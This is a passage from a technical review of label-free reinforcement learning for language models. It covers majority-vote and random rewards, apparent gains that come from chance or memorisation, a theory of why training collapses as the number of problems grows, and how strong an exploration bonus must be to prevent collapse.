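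Response length can have a similar effect. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored slightly below the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Both models ran in "thinking" mode, which produces long deliberation, with responses limited to about 4,000 tokens. Training with the length penalty, which ignored answers and confidence, raised Qwen3-8B's score by 22 points, slightly more than ground-truth training did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the penalty taught the model to finish before the limit. If so, much of the gain came from ability the model already had but couldn't show within the limit.

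### Improvement from random rewards

Rewards that carry no information produced a more surprising result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with five different rewards and measured the change on MATH-500.

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
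| Incorrect label | it matches a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a boxed answer | 13.8 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority-vote rewards beat random rewards by less than six points. Zuo and colleagues reported some of their largest TTRL gains on this model, and Shafayat and colleagues ran most of their experiments on it. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, ground-truth rewards did clearly better even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

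Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It did so in 65% of responses before training and about 90% or more afterward. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. If those two rates had stayed fixed, a complete switch to code would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 60.9%, or 11.5 points. That is about half the gain from random rewards, so something else must also have improved.

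Random rewards can still favor some behaviors, and one explanation is GRPO's clipping rule, which typically stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability has grown by 20%. A token at 0.5 reaches that limit at 0.6, but a token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the rule never limits its increase. Random updates could then drift toward whatever the model already does most. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* adopts this explanation.

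*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accepts the clipping effect but argues that it helps Qwen recall test answers it had already seen. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations, arguing that clipping is too weak to provide a learning signal and that a strong model benefits because it produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

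Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that last idea by training two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on the same stored solutions to synthetic arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of the model's main pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. When the earlier checkpoint had written the solutions, it gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs, and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain why the later one gained more.

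Chance made the results vary widely between runs, which the averages don't show. In the 4.5-point case, one of the 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for nearly all of the average gain. Still, the experiment shows that even uninformative training can sometimes bring out abilities that a model's current score doesn't reveal. Two other OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5% before training, but their best runs with ground-truth rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

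Nobody has settled which explanation is right, and each may hold for some models. If training with an internal reward improves Qwen2.5-Math, that is weak evidence that the reward was informative, unless a random reward does clearly worse under the same conditions. This also weakens the best evidence that TTRL goes beyond the model's original majority answers, because that evidence comes from two Qwen2.5-Math models.

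### Checking gains against a model that never trained

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked for new ability problem by problem. A common test counts a problem as newly learned if the original model never solved it in a fixed number of attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. To see how often this happens by chance, they tested an unchanged copy of Qwen3-8B twice, with 128 attempts per problem. On the second run, it solved 7 of the 25 AIME problems it had missed on the first, so the test would have counted 28% of them as newly learned.

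Rare successes can make a problem look newly learned when the model hasn't changed. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, it has a 53% chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts and a 47% chance of solving it at least once in the next 128. About a quarter of such problems would therefore look newly learned.

Xu and colleagues replaced this count with a stricter comparison. They pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. They then used a statistical test to decide whether the trained model's success rate on a problem was really higher. The test detected no improvements when they applied it to the untrained model. They then looked at the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times.

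| Training | AIME accuracy, % | Rare problems improved, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating its own majority-answer solutions (three seeds) | 18.0 → 21.3, 17.8 → 16.3, 17.9 → 18.6 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Imitating its own correct solutions | 17.7 → 19.5 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning with the majority-vote reward | 17.6 → 19.2 | 1 |
| Imitating a stronger model's correct solutions (three seeds) | 18.0 → 31.0, 17.7 → 32.4, 17.7 → 33.5 | 10, 11, 8 |

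Learning from its own solutions hardly helped the model with problems it almost never solved, even when an answer key selected the solutions. The main obstacle was therefore the shortage of good solutions to learn from rather than the missing key, and the stronger model supplied such solutions. On the ten problems the untrained model never solved, the difference between learning from the stronger model's solutions and learning from the majority-vote ones was too small to be conclusive.

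Self-training also made the model fail some problems it had previously solved, a loss that may not show up in average accuracy. On a separate set of 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, training it to imitate majority-answer solutions made it fail 88 problems it had previously solved, compared with a typical 8 for an unchanged model. Training it to imitate correct solutions made it fail 106 such problems, even though average accuracy rose by 5.6 points.

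These runs lasted only about 270 optimizer steps on one model and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, so they can't rule out that longer self-training would produce new abilities. The reinforcement-learning runs on AIME also couldn't usefully have continued, because all three seeds ended in endless repetition, after one, two and three large updates. In one of them, during an update just before the end, the accuracy of the majority answers on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1% and the rollouts agreed more often, while the share of test responses that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

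## Why collapse depends on the number of training problems

Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable when trained on 128 problems but collapsed on 512 in equally long runs, a difference that the model's starting ability cannot explain. In October 2026, Ding traced it to the parameters that all problems share, using a mathematical model simple enough to calculate the number of problems at which collapse should begin.

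### One problem on its own

Each problem in the model has two possible answers, + and −. The network answers + with probability p. Its preference is easier to track as a logit, z = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when the two answers are equally likely, positive when + is more likely and negative when − is more likely. At each update the network samples three answers, and each one that matches the majority receives a reward of 1. The update uses REINFORCE without comparing rewards among the three answers.

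When the answers split two to one, the pushes toward + and − cancel on average, so only unanimous groups matter. Three + answers occur with probability p³ and raise z in proportion to 1 − p. Three − answers occur with probability (1 − p)³ and lower z in proportion to p. The average push on z, called the drift, is therefore

F(z) = p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The drift always favors the answer that is already ahead, which is ordinary sharpening. It is zero at even odds, strongest at a logit of about 1.32 (p = 0.79), and fades as the network becomes certain. With three samples, GRPO learns only from groups that split two to one, not from unanimous ones. Its drift is the same function multiplied by 1.41, so the choice of algorithm changes only the speed.

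### A parameter that all problems share

Ding then trains N such problems together and writes the logit of problem i as

z_i = u_i + λv.

Each problem i has its own parameter u_i. All problems share v, and the coupling λ sets how strongly v affects them. In a language model, v could represent any habit that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for a particular number.

Suppose half the problems start at a logit of 0.5 and the other half at −0.5, so their pushes on v cancel. If random variation in sampling then raises every logit by 0.1, the problems at 0.6 push v upward with a drift of 0.067, while those at −0.4 push it downward with a drift of 0.047. The upward push is stronger, so the shift grows. If the problems had started at 2 and −2, the same shift would have produced an upward push of 0.076 and a downward push of 0.084, and the shift would have shrunk.

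A small shift shared across problems grows while the model is undecided, with logits below about 1.32 in absolute value (p between 0.21 and 0.79), because the drift there still increases with confidence. On problems where the model is more confident, the shift is suppressed.

### The race between sharpening and the shared shift

The growth is temporary, because each problem sharpens and eventually leaves the undecided range. In one pass through the data, each u_i receives one push and v receives N. Adding problems therefore speeds up the shared shift without speeding up the sharpening that would stop it. By the time the problems leave the undecided range, the shift has grown by a factor of

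(maximum drift / starting drift)^(λ²N).

The coupling appears squared because a problem's push reaches v through λ, and the change in v reaches the other problems through λ again.

In Ding's simulations, collapse became as likely as not when this factor reached about e^2.6, or 13. At that point the shift was large enough to overturn the problems that leaned the other way. The critical number of problems is therefore

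N ≈ 2.6 / (λ² × log(maximum drift / starting drift)).

With λ = 0.1 and starting logits of size 0.5, the starting drift is 0.058, the maximum is 0.096, and the log of their ratio is 0.514. The formula then gives 2.6 / (0.01 × 0.514), or about 506 problems. The shift grows only 1.7-fold with 100 problems, but would grow about 29,000-fold with 2,000.

The simulated threshold for these settings was about 536. Its agreement with the prediction is weak evidence on its own, since Ding obtained the constant 2.6 by fitting simulations. Stronger evidence is that roughly the same constant, between 2.1 and 3.6, fits 12 sets of simulations whose thresholds range from 60 to 8,740 problems. The similarity to the 512 problems on which Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed is a coincidence, because Ding chose λ = 0.1 rather than measuring it in a language model.

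The mechanism fits the design of that experiment. He et al. kept the amount of training constant, so the shared parameters received 19,200 pushes regardless of the size of the set. Each problem came up 600 times in the smallest set, which gave it ample opportunity to settle, but only about once in the largest, where it could stay undecided throughout. The model also allows collapse within a pass or two. With Ding's step size and λ = 0.1, a shared shift on 17,000 undecided problems would grow almost eightfold in the first pass.

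### Confidence matters more than training time

In the simulations, the majority answer was initially correct on 80% of problems. Above the critical number of problems, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level with two possible answers, while the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999. Near the critical number, runs with identical settings sometimes collapsed and sometimes did not, and the outcome was settled within about the first 100 of 300 passes.

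Runs on up to 256 problems remained stable even when Ding extended them to 3,000 passes. Populations that started with logits of 1.4 or more were also stable at couplings of up to 0.3, and none of their problems changed its answer. Their runs lasted 3,000 passes on sets of up to 4,096 problems and 600 passes on 16,384. In this model, a long run is safe if few enough problems are undecided at once. A mixed population can still collapse, but only with more problems. When 30% of the problems started with logits of 0.3 and the rest with 2.0, the threshold was about 14,700 problems.

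This would explain why base models, which start with higher entropy, tend to collapse sooner than fine-tuned ones. It also suggests training first on problems the model is already confident about, or dividing a large set into small chunks. Ding proposes both methods but hasn't tested them. Any shift left over from one chunk would carry into the next.

Batch size matters much less. Increasing it from 8 to 128 problems only raised the threshold from 355 to 765.

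Larger groups of rollouts were safer in Ding's GRPO simulations, where the threshold rose from 548 problems with three rollouts to 1,557 with 16. In He and colleagues' experiments, however, runs with 16 or 32 rollouts collapsed before those with 8. These results may be compatible, because Ding adjusted the step size for each group size and measured how many problems it takes to cause collapse, while He and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed and measured how soon collapse came on a large set. For problems near even odds, Ding's equations give a drift that rises more than twice as steeply with 32 rollouts as with 8. Larger groups could therefore collapse sooner on a set far above the threshold, as they did in He and colleagues' runs.

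### Removing the shared direction from a small Transformer

A real network has many shared parameters, so Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each input was six digits, and the correct answer was + if the first three added up to more than the last three. After brief training with labels, the networks were right 82% to 92% of the time. Ding then trained them on majority votes alone for 100 passes, and counted a run as collapsed if more than three quarters of the training problems ended with the same answer.

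One version, the plain network, used its output directly as its answer. The other, the antisymmetric network, processed each input twice, with the two halves swapped the second time, and subtracted one output from the other. Swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer, so the subtraction suits the task. It also removes the shared direction, because it cancels any change that moves all outputs the same way. Ding could then restore that direction in controlled amounts by adding a bias to the output.

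| Network | Shared direction | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric | removed | 0 of 168 |
| Antisymmetric | restored, weak | 132 of 168 |
| Antisymmetric | restored, strong | 335 of 336 |
| Plain | present from the start | 190 of 252 |

This is good evidence of causation, at least in a small network, because the restored bias was the only difference between the antisymmetric runs that never collapsed and those that nearly always did.

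The plain network also collapsed more often on larger sets of problems. With the less accurate starting model and a sampling temperature of 1, none of the six runs on 16 problems collapsed, while all six did at each size of 512 or more. Raising the temperature makes the network less certain, and it increased the number of collapsed runs from 29 of 42 at temperature 1 to 34 at temperature 2 and 37 at temperature 3. With the more accurate starting model, the numbers were 17, 35 and 38.

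Training on one problem can also protect others by making the network more confident in its existing answers to them, which moves those problems out of the undecided range sooner. In Ding's equations, if this protective coupling is strong enough relative to the shared coupling, no number of problems causes collapse. Simulations with strong protective coupling stayed stable on up to 32,768 problems. Pretrained language models might have such protection, but Ding did not test any.

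### What the starting network failed to predict

If the theory were accurate enough, measurements of a network before training would show whether it would collapse. To test this, Ding measured each Transformer's shared and protective couplings and ran the simulation with those values and the network's starting logits. The predictions were correct for 71% of 154 combinations of network, settings and number of problems, slightly below the 73% that always predicting collapse would have achieved.

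The predictions ranked the runs well. When one run collapsed and another did not, the simulation had assigned the collapsed run the higher risk about 87% of the time. But it underestimated the danger, predicting an average risk of 46% when 71% of runs collapsed. In 43 combinations, the simulation predicted stability but the network usually collapsed. The opposite error occurred only once.

The theory's prediction was most clearly wrong for the more accurate plain network at a temperature of 1. Almost all of that network's problems started outside the undecided range, so the theory predicted essentially no growth in the shared shift, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

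The couplings change as the network learns, which causes part of the trouble. In one antisymmetric network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass, while the shared coupling only halved. The couplings in the plain networks changed much less, so this does not explain those networks' unexpected collapses. Ding suggests two other possible causes: chance imbalances in the starting answers of small sets, and additional shared directions that the simplified model omits.

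### Balanced answers that are still wrong

The additional directions also made Ding's proposed remedy fail, although it worked in the simple model. Because the collapsed network gives every problem the same answer, Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. In the simple model, giving this reward a weight of 0.5 or more prevented collapse on every set tested, up to 8,192 problems, and preserved accuracy.

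In the plain Transformer, none of the 24 runs that used the same reward with a weight of at least 0.5 collapsed to a single answer, while seven of the eight runs without it did. Even with the reward, accuracy still fell to chance. The network became confident and gave + and − about equally often, but it chose between them using a rule unrelated to the task.

Such a rule can emerge in the same way as a single answer. Suppose a parameter makes + more likely for inputs with one feature and less likely for those without it. If half the inputs have the feature, changing that parameter shifts the probability of + on every problem but keeps the totals balanced, so the balancing reward does not oppose the change. Majority votes can then amplify it just as they amplified the common shift. Ding found several such directions in the starting network. On a scale where one problem's effect on its own logit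 was 94, the single-answer direction had a strength of 14,500, and the next three had strengths of 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300.

An operator who watched only for repeated answers would have judged these runs healthy. According to the theory, a full remedy must suppress every strong shared direction that does not support the network's current answers. That would prevent this kind of drift, but it would not show whether those answers were right.

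### Blocking the answer tokens in language models

The closest parallel in real language models is *Don't Peek at the Answer*, which trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 MATH problems. As accuracy collapsed under majority voting, each batch contained fewer different final answers, until the model gave the same answer across whole batches. The final-answer tokens diverged from the reference model much faster than the reasoning tokens did.

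The proposed method, outcome-masked GRPO, still rewards agreement between answers but does not update the model on the answer tokens. The reward can then change the final answer only through the reasoning and formatting. Training stayed stable for ten passes, or 75,000 problems, which is somewhat more than in He and colleagues' most stable run, although it took only about 590 steps. When the researchers removed only the mask, training collapsed again.

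They also tried partial masks. Training was stable when the answer tokens had a quarter of their normal weight, but half the weight led to a gradual decline and three quarters led to rapid collapse. This resembles the Transformer experiment, where a stronger shared direction caused more collapse.

The paper's theoretical argument is similar to Ding's. An output bias that favors one answer affects every problem, so an answer that wins more votes overall becomes more likely on every problem and wins even more votes. A KL penalty does little to prevent this, because changing a few answer tokens increases the penalty less than changing a whole solution. The paper calls the resulting collapse inevitable, but its argument does not depend on the number of problems, so it would also predict collapse in the runs on 32 problems that stayed stable. Ding's argument adds the missing condition that collapse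 depends on whether the shared shift outpaces sharpening.

These experiments did not vary the number of problems, so they do not test Ding's threshold. Masking could also still allow collapse in other ways, because the answer still depends on hidden states that all problems share. Apparently, either ten passes were too few for another shared direction to take over, or the remaining directions were too weak. Using a larger model did not remove the need for a remedy, since Qwen3-14B-Base avoided an immediate collapse under plain majority voting but still declined late in training.

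### A proof that promises confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), a theoretical paper, seems to point the other way. It proves that repeated self-rewarding is stable and overcomes a poor starting model. The reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own response. In each round, the model writes pairs of responses to n prompts, and training fits a new model to the difference in reward within each pair. The ideal new model raises every old probability to the power 1 + 1/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

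The proof requires β to be at most about 1/√n, so each round changes the model's probabilities drastically. With n = 10,000 prompts, β would be around 0.01. If one response started with probability 0.40 and another with 0.30, the odds in favor of the first would be about four trillion to one after a single ideal round.

The theorem counts a prompt as a failure if the final model gives its own most probable response a probability of 1 − δ or less, where δ is a chosen tolerance. Whether the response is correct doesn't matter. A model that answers 1 to every problem with complete certainty has no failures, so the collapse that Ding describes is a perfect success by this measure. The appendix treats growth in a quantity called the policy condition number as a sign of overconfidence, but overconfidence makes this number fall. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the top response,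 so it is 2 for a model that gives its top response a probability of 0.5 and 1 for a model that is certain.

After T rounds, the share of prompts that fail is at most about

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)],

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here κ is the condition number of the starting model, c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its top response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and its runner-up.

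Extra rounds can at most halve the quantity in brackets. The second term shrinks as T grows, but it is never larger than the first, because c also covers the starting model and so by definition κ cannot exceed 1/c. Fu and colleagues conclude from the shrinking second term that repetition overcomes a bad start, but most of the protection against one comes from assuming that c is not too small.

Majority-vote training does not satisfy the theorem's conditions:

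| Condition in the proof | Majority-vote training |
|---|---|
| The reward is the log-probability of the whole response | The reward depends on whether the final answer wins a vote |
| Each round fits a new model to the rewards, with a weak KL penalty | GRPO takes small, clipped steps |
| The model can represent the ideal result of each update | Unknown |
| The top response always has probability at least c | True only for a minute c when solutions are long |
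| The top response always leads by at least γ | A majority answer that changes gradually must pass through a near-tie |
| The proof covers a finite set of models or a simple linear type | Fu and colleagues leave Transformers as an open problem |

The condition on c is especially hard to meet for reasoning models, because the probability of a whole solution shrinks with every token. If each token has probability 0.9, then even with γ and δ set to 1, the bound is uninformative for 100-token solutions unless n exceeds about 38,000 prompts per round. For 1,000-token solutions, n would have to exceed 10^45.

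## How much exploration prevents collapse

Once the correct answer stops appearing among the rollouts, no reward can reinforce it. Adding a training term that keeps the answers varied, such as a bonus for rare ones, can help prevent this. Researchers call this exploration and usually set its strength by trial and error. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong it has to be.

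They call a problem collapsed when one answer takes nearly all the probability, whether or not that answer is right. A model can become more accurate while its problems collapse in this sense, so the term used below is "collapse onto one answer", to distinguish it from a lasting loss of accuracy.

### Three regimes for one problem

The theory treats a single problem with n possible answers. In its simplest version, an answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it, which is just its own probability p. A smoothing term of strength c pulls all answers toward equal probability. Each answer's logit then changes at the rate

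p × (p − S) + c × (1/n − p),

where S, the sum of the squared probabilities, is the average reward. The first part raises answers that earn more than the average, which is sharpening. The second lowers every answer with a probability above 1/n.

Suppose one answer leads with probability M and the others share the rest equally. The leader gains probability if

c < n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

and loses it if c is larger. The right-hand side is 1/n when the leader has no lead, rises to n/(4(n − 1)) when M = 0.5, and falls to zero as M approaches 1. If c is below 1/n, even a tiny lead grows until one answer dominates. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), every lead disappears. Between these boundaries, the outcome depends on how large the lead was at the start.

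With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and 10/36, or about 0.278. The table shows where the leading answer's probability ends up.

| Strength c | Leader starts at 0.15 | at 0.30 | at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Preventing collapse takes the least exploration early, before one answer has gained much probability. Holding back a leading answer with probability 0.15 takes an exploration strength of about 0.14, and holding back one with probability 0.30 takes 0.23. But the spread-out state is not useful, because a model that gives all ten answers the same probability has lost whatever it had learned about the problem.

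Hwang and Hwang tested the boundaries on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. Groups of 16 rollouts lower both boundaries by an eighth, to 0.0875 and 0.243. When they started from a collapsed model and slowly raised the strength c over 900 steps, most questions escaped collapse at 0.243 in three runs and at 0.240 in the fourth. When they started from a spread-out model and lowered c, it collapsed between 0.103 and 0.119. The model's behavior at a given strength therefore depended on where it had started, as the theory predicts. The model also tended to settle on the same letter for every question, a sign that the problems affect one another, which a one-problem theory omits.

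An exploration strength tuned for one reward does not carry over to another. For the majority-vote reward with ten answers and 16 rollouts, the boundaries are 0.363 and 0.766 when rewards are not divided by their standard deviation.

### Where the bonus enters the update

In this theory, smoothing prevents collapse only by erasing the model's preferences. A bonus for rare answers can prevent collapse while keeping the leading answer ahead. Each rollout's bonus is a coefficient times −log of the share of its group that gave the same answer. The minimum coefficient needed to prevent collapse depends on whether the bonus is added before or after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

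Suppose seven of eight rollouts give the same answer and the eighth gives a different one. The vote gives each of the seven a reward of 1 and the eighth a reward of 0. The bonus is 0.13 for each of the seven and 2.08 for the eighth, a difference of log 7, or 1.95. If training adds the bonus before dividing by the standard deviation, the eighth rollout has the higher total whenever the bonus coefficient exceeds 1/log 7, or 0.514. The division changes the size of its advantage but not the sign. For a group of G rollouts with one differing answer, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1).

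If the bonus is added after the rewards are divided by their standard deviation, the dissenter has an advantage of −2.65 from the vote. Its bonus exceeds the group's average bonus by 1.70, so the coefficient must be at least 2.65/1.70, or 1.55, to offset that. The standard deviation is small in a nearly unanimous group, so dividing by it magnifies the vote reward but not the bonus.

That calculation applies to a model that has almost settled on one answer. Hwang and Hwang also computed the coefficient that protects a model whose answers still vary. The table assumes one leading answer and free-form alternatives that all differ from one another.

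| Rollouts per group | Bonus before division | After division, answers still varied | After division, nearly collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.514 | 1.375 | 1.554 |
| 16 | 0.369 | 0.938 | 1.526 |
| 32 | 0.291 | 0.705 | 1.674 |
| 64 | 0.241 | 0.565 | 1.946 |

A bonus added after the division must be 2.3 to 2.7 times as strong to prevent collapse, or about three times as strong when there are only ten possible answers. Undoing a collapse takes a bonus up to eight times as strong. A bonus added before the division can also be too strong. If its coefficient is above 1/log 2 (about 1.44), even two agreeing rollouts receive less reward than rollouts that match no others, and the model scatters its answers.

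On the 64 multiple-choice questions, every run at 0.8 times the predicted threshold collapsed onto single answers, and no run at about 1.2 times the threshold did. This held for both placements, all four group sizes and both random seeds.

### Free-form answers to 128 problems

In the most realistic test, Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that about half of the model's initial majority answers were wrong. They first taught the model the answer format, then ran 200 steps without a KL penalty, using 16 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. They counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of its sampled answers were the same, and excluded problems that had nearly settled on one answer before training.

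The table gives averages over runs, in percent. Pass@k is again the chance that at least one of k solutions is correct. For "best of 32", a separate model that grades reasoning steps picked one of the 32 solutions.

| Run | Problems collapsed | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Majority answer correct | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 35.4 | 81.6 | 53.7 | 60.3 |
| No bonus (6 seeds) | 72.5 | 48.1 | 56.1 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
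| 0.6 before division (6 seeds) | 0.6 | 36.5 | 71.0 | 51.8 | 56.9 |
| 0.6 after division (5 seeds) | 71.7 | 48.7 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 52.8 |
| 1.45 after division (3 seeds) | 13.0 | 40.4 | 70.8 | 47.9 | – |

An exploration bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 prevented collapse onto one answer in all six seeds when it was added before the division, but in none of five seeds when it was added after. In tests of other coefficients, the threshold for preventing collapse was between 0.45 and 0.6 when the bonus was added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 when it was added after. The predicted thresholds, 0.514 and 1.375, fall within these ranges.

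The bonus lowered single-answer accuracy (pass@1). Without it, the model learned to give its majority answer almost every time, so pass@1 rose toward 50%, the share of problems with a correct majority. Pass@32 fell toward the same figure, because sampling the same answer 32 times is little better than sampling it once. With the bonus, the majority answer made up only 56% to 67% of the samples, so over a third of the solutions were wrong even when that answer was right. But the correct answer was more likely to still appear among the samples when the majority was wrong.

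Stability, as defined earlier, also requires improvement over the starting model, and the run with the early bonus improved pass@1 by only about one point. The bonus mainly helps someone who can check or rank several solutions. Even then, the untrained model had the best results on both pass@32 and best of 32, so the bonus recovered only part of what was lost in training.

With a coefficient of 1.45, the late bonus kept about as many correct answers available as the early bonus did at 0.6, and its pass@1 was higher. The right coefficient depends on where the bonus is placed, but the test does not show that the early position gives better results when both coefficients are suitable. The late-bonus runs may, however, have been collapsing slowly, since the share of collapsed problems was still rising in the second half of training.

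Stronger bonuses did more harm. With a bonus of 0.8 before the division, pass@1 fell to 24.3% in two runs, and the third run stopped producing answers in the required format. With a bonus of 2.3 after the division, the model gave an average of about 26 different answers in 32 solutions to the same problem, and pass@1 was 7.7%. The useful range of bonuses is narrow, and an operator without correct answers would not see accuracy falling.

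The test also provides little evidence about collapse on large problem sets, because its 200 steps covered only 3,200 problems, counting repeats, and majority-vote runs by He and colleagues on 128 problems were stable without any bonus.

A bonus can also weaken as agreement grows. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the majority-vote reward by a measure of the group's agreement, and a rare-answer reward by one minus that measure, before the division. When seven rollouts agree and one differs, the formula's mildest setting gives each of the seven about 0.529 and the other 0.527. Sharper settings widen the gap. By the sign test above, such a bonus would slow collapse onto one answer but not prevent it. The measured benefit is small. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct averaged 38.5% on six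 mathematics benchmarks with this method, against 38.1% with TTRL.

### Temperature, clipping, KL penalties and entropy bonuses

Raising the sampling temperature makes the rollouts more varied, but this theory does not count it as exploration. If training also computes probabilities at the higher temperature, the model follows the same path at a different speed. In 62 of 64 small simulations with various temperatures and optimizers, the model collapsed onto the same answer. This fits He and colleagues' finding that a temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse under confidence rewards but did not prevent it. The theory does not explain why Ding's small Transformers collapsed more often at higher temperatures, which probably depends on how problems interact.

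When exploration is a term in the loss, clipping and the choice of optimizer don't move the boundaries, but they can still determine the outcome between them. In a small test network, the Adam optimizer left the spread-out state at exploration strengths where plain gradient descent stayed in it, because Adam takes large steps even when the gradient is mostly noise.

A KL penalty acts as exploration because it pulls the model back toward a reference model that still gives varied answers. But the usual penalties are far too weak to prevent collapse. TTRL uses a weight of 0.001, and Hwang and Hwang put the lower boundary for smoothing under a majority-vote reward at more than 300 times that. The comparison is rough, because a real penalty acts on tokens and its reference model does not treat all answers equally. Even so, it helps explain why a weight of 0.005 delayed collapse under majority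 voting by about 40 steps in He and colleagues' work. GRPO also adds the penalty after dividing by the rewards' standard deviation, so the penalty weakens relative to the vote as the rollouts come to agree.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability, can prevent collapse onto one answer if it is strong enough. For ten answers, 16 rollouts and a majority-vote reward without the division, the boundaries for its strength are 0.363 and 0.546. These figures apply to a bonus on the entropy of the final answers. Most training code instead rewards the entropy of individual tokens, usually with a much smaller weight, so the theory doesn't give the right setting for that code. Token entropy can also be high while every solution ends in the same answer, as in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model.

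### Why the wrong majority stays ahead

Exploration that treats all answers alike, whatever its strength, cannot correct a wrong majority. Suppose a wrong answer leads the correct one. For the correct answer to overtake it, their probabilities would first have to be equal. A rule that depends only on how common each answer is would then change both equally, so they would stay equal from then on. The order of the answers therefore never changes, and this exploration affects only whether the model settles on an answer and how firmly.

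Random sampling and shared parameters can reverse the order in practice. In the test on 128 problems, the runs with the bonus corrected 14.7% of the initially wrong majorities but lost 16.6% of the initially correct ones. Without the bonus, the figures were 9.9% and 14.7%. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving majority accuracy slightly below its starting point in both cases.

Correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that depends on an answer's content, such as the code-based checks that Liao and colleagues use to give some votes extra weight. Exploration is still useful with such a check, because the check can only pick a correct answer if the model still produces one.

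### Rewarding new reasoning within the majority

EVOL-RL, from Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, rewards varied reasoning without favoring rare answers over common ones. As in TTRL, the model votes with 64 solutions and trains on 32 of them. A second model turns the reasoning in each solution into a vector, so that software can measure how similar two solutions are. A solution's novelty is high if it differs both from the typical solution on its side of the vote and from its closest match in the whole group. The reward then depends on the vote first and novelty second:

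- Solutions with the majority answer earn between 0.5 and 1.
- Solutions with a minority answer earn between −1 and −0.5.
- Solutions without a valid answer earn −1.

EVOL-RL rewards a new route to the majority answer more than a near-copy of an existing one, and it penalizes unusual minority solutions less. It also adds a small reward for token entropy, with a weight of 0.003, and lets a token's probability rise by 28% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further.

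Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH-500 questions without their answers. The table gives the results in percent.

| Test | Measure | Untrained | TTRL | EVOL-RL | EVOL-RL without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | pass@1 | 67.4 | 79.3 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| MATH-500 | pass@16 | 89.6 | 83.2 | 93.8 | 88.7 |
| AIME 2024 | pass@1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| AIME 2024 | pass@16 | 32.4 | 28.0 | 43.2 | 27.0 |
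| AIME 2025 | pass@1 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 16.1 | 11.1 |
| AIME 2025 | pass@16 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 41.9 | 34.8 |

EVOL-RL improved both measures, whereas Hwang and Hwang's bonus improved one at the expense of the other. One likely reason is that EVOL-RL never rewards a rollout for abandoning the majority answer. The problems also differ, since Hwang and Hwang deliberately chose a set on which the majority answer was wrong for about half the problems.

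Solutions also became shorter at first under both methods. With TTRL they stayed short, at about 490 tokens by step 105. With EVOL-RL they grew from about 590 tokens at step 40 to about 1,980 at step 105, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose along with length. Rewarding alternative solutions can therefore keep majority-vote training from ending in short reasoning.

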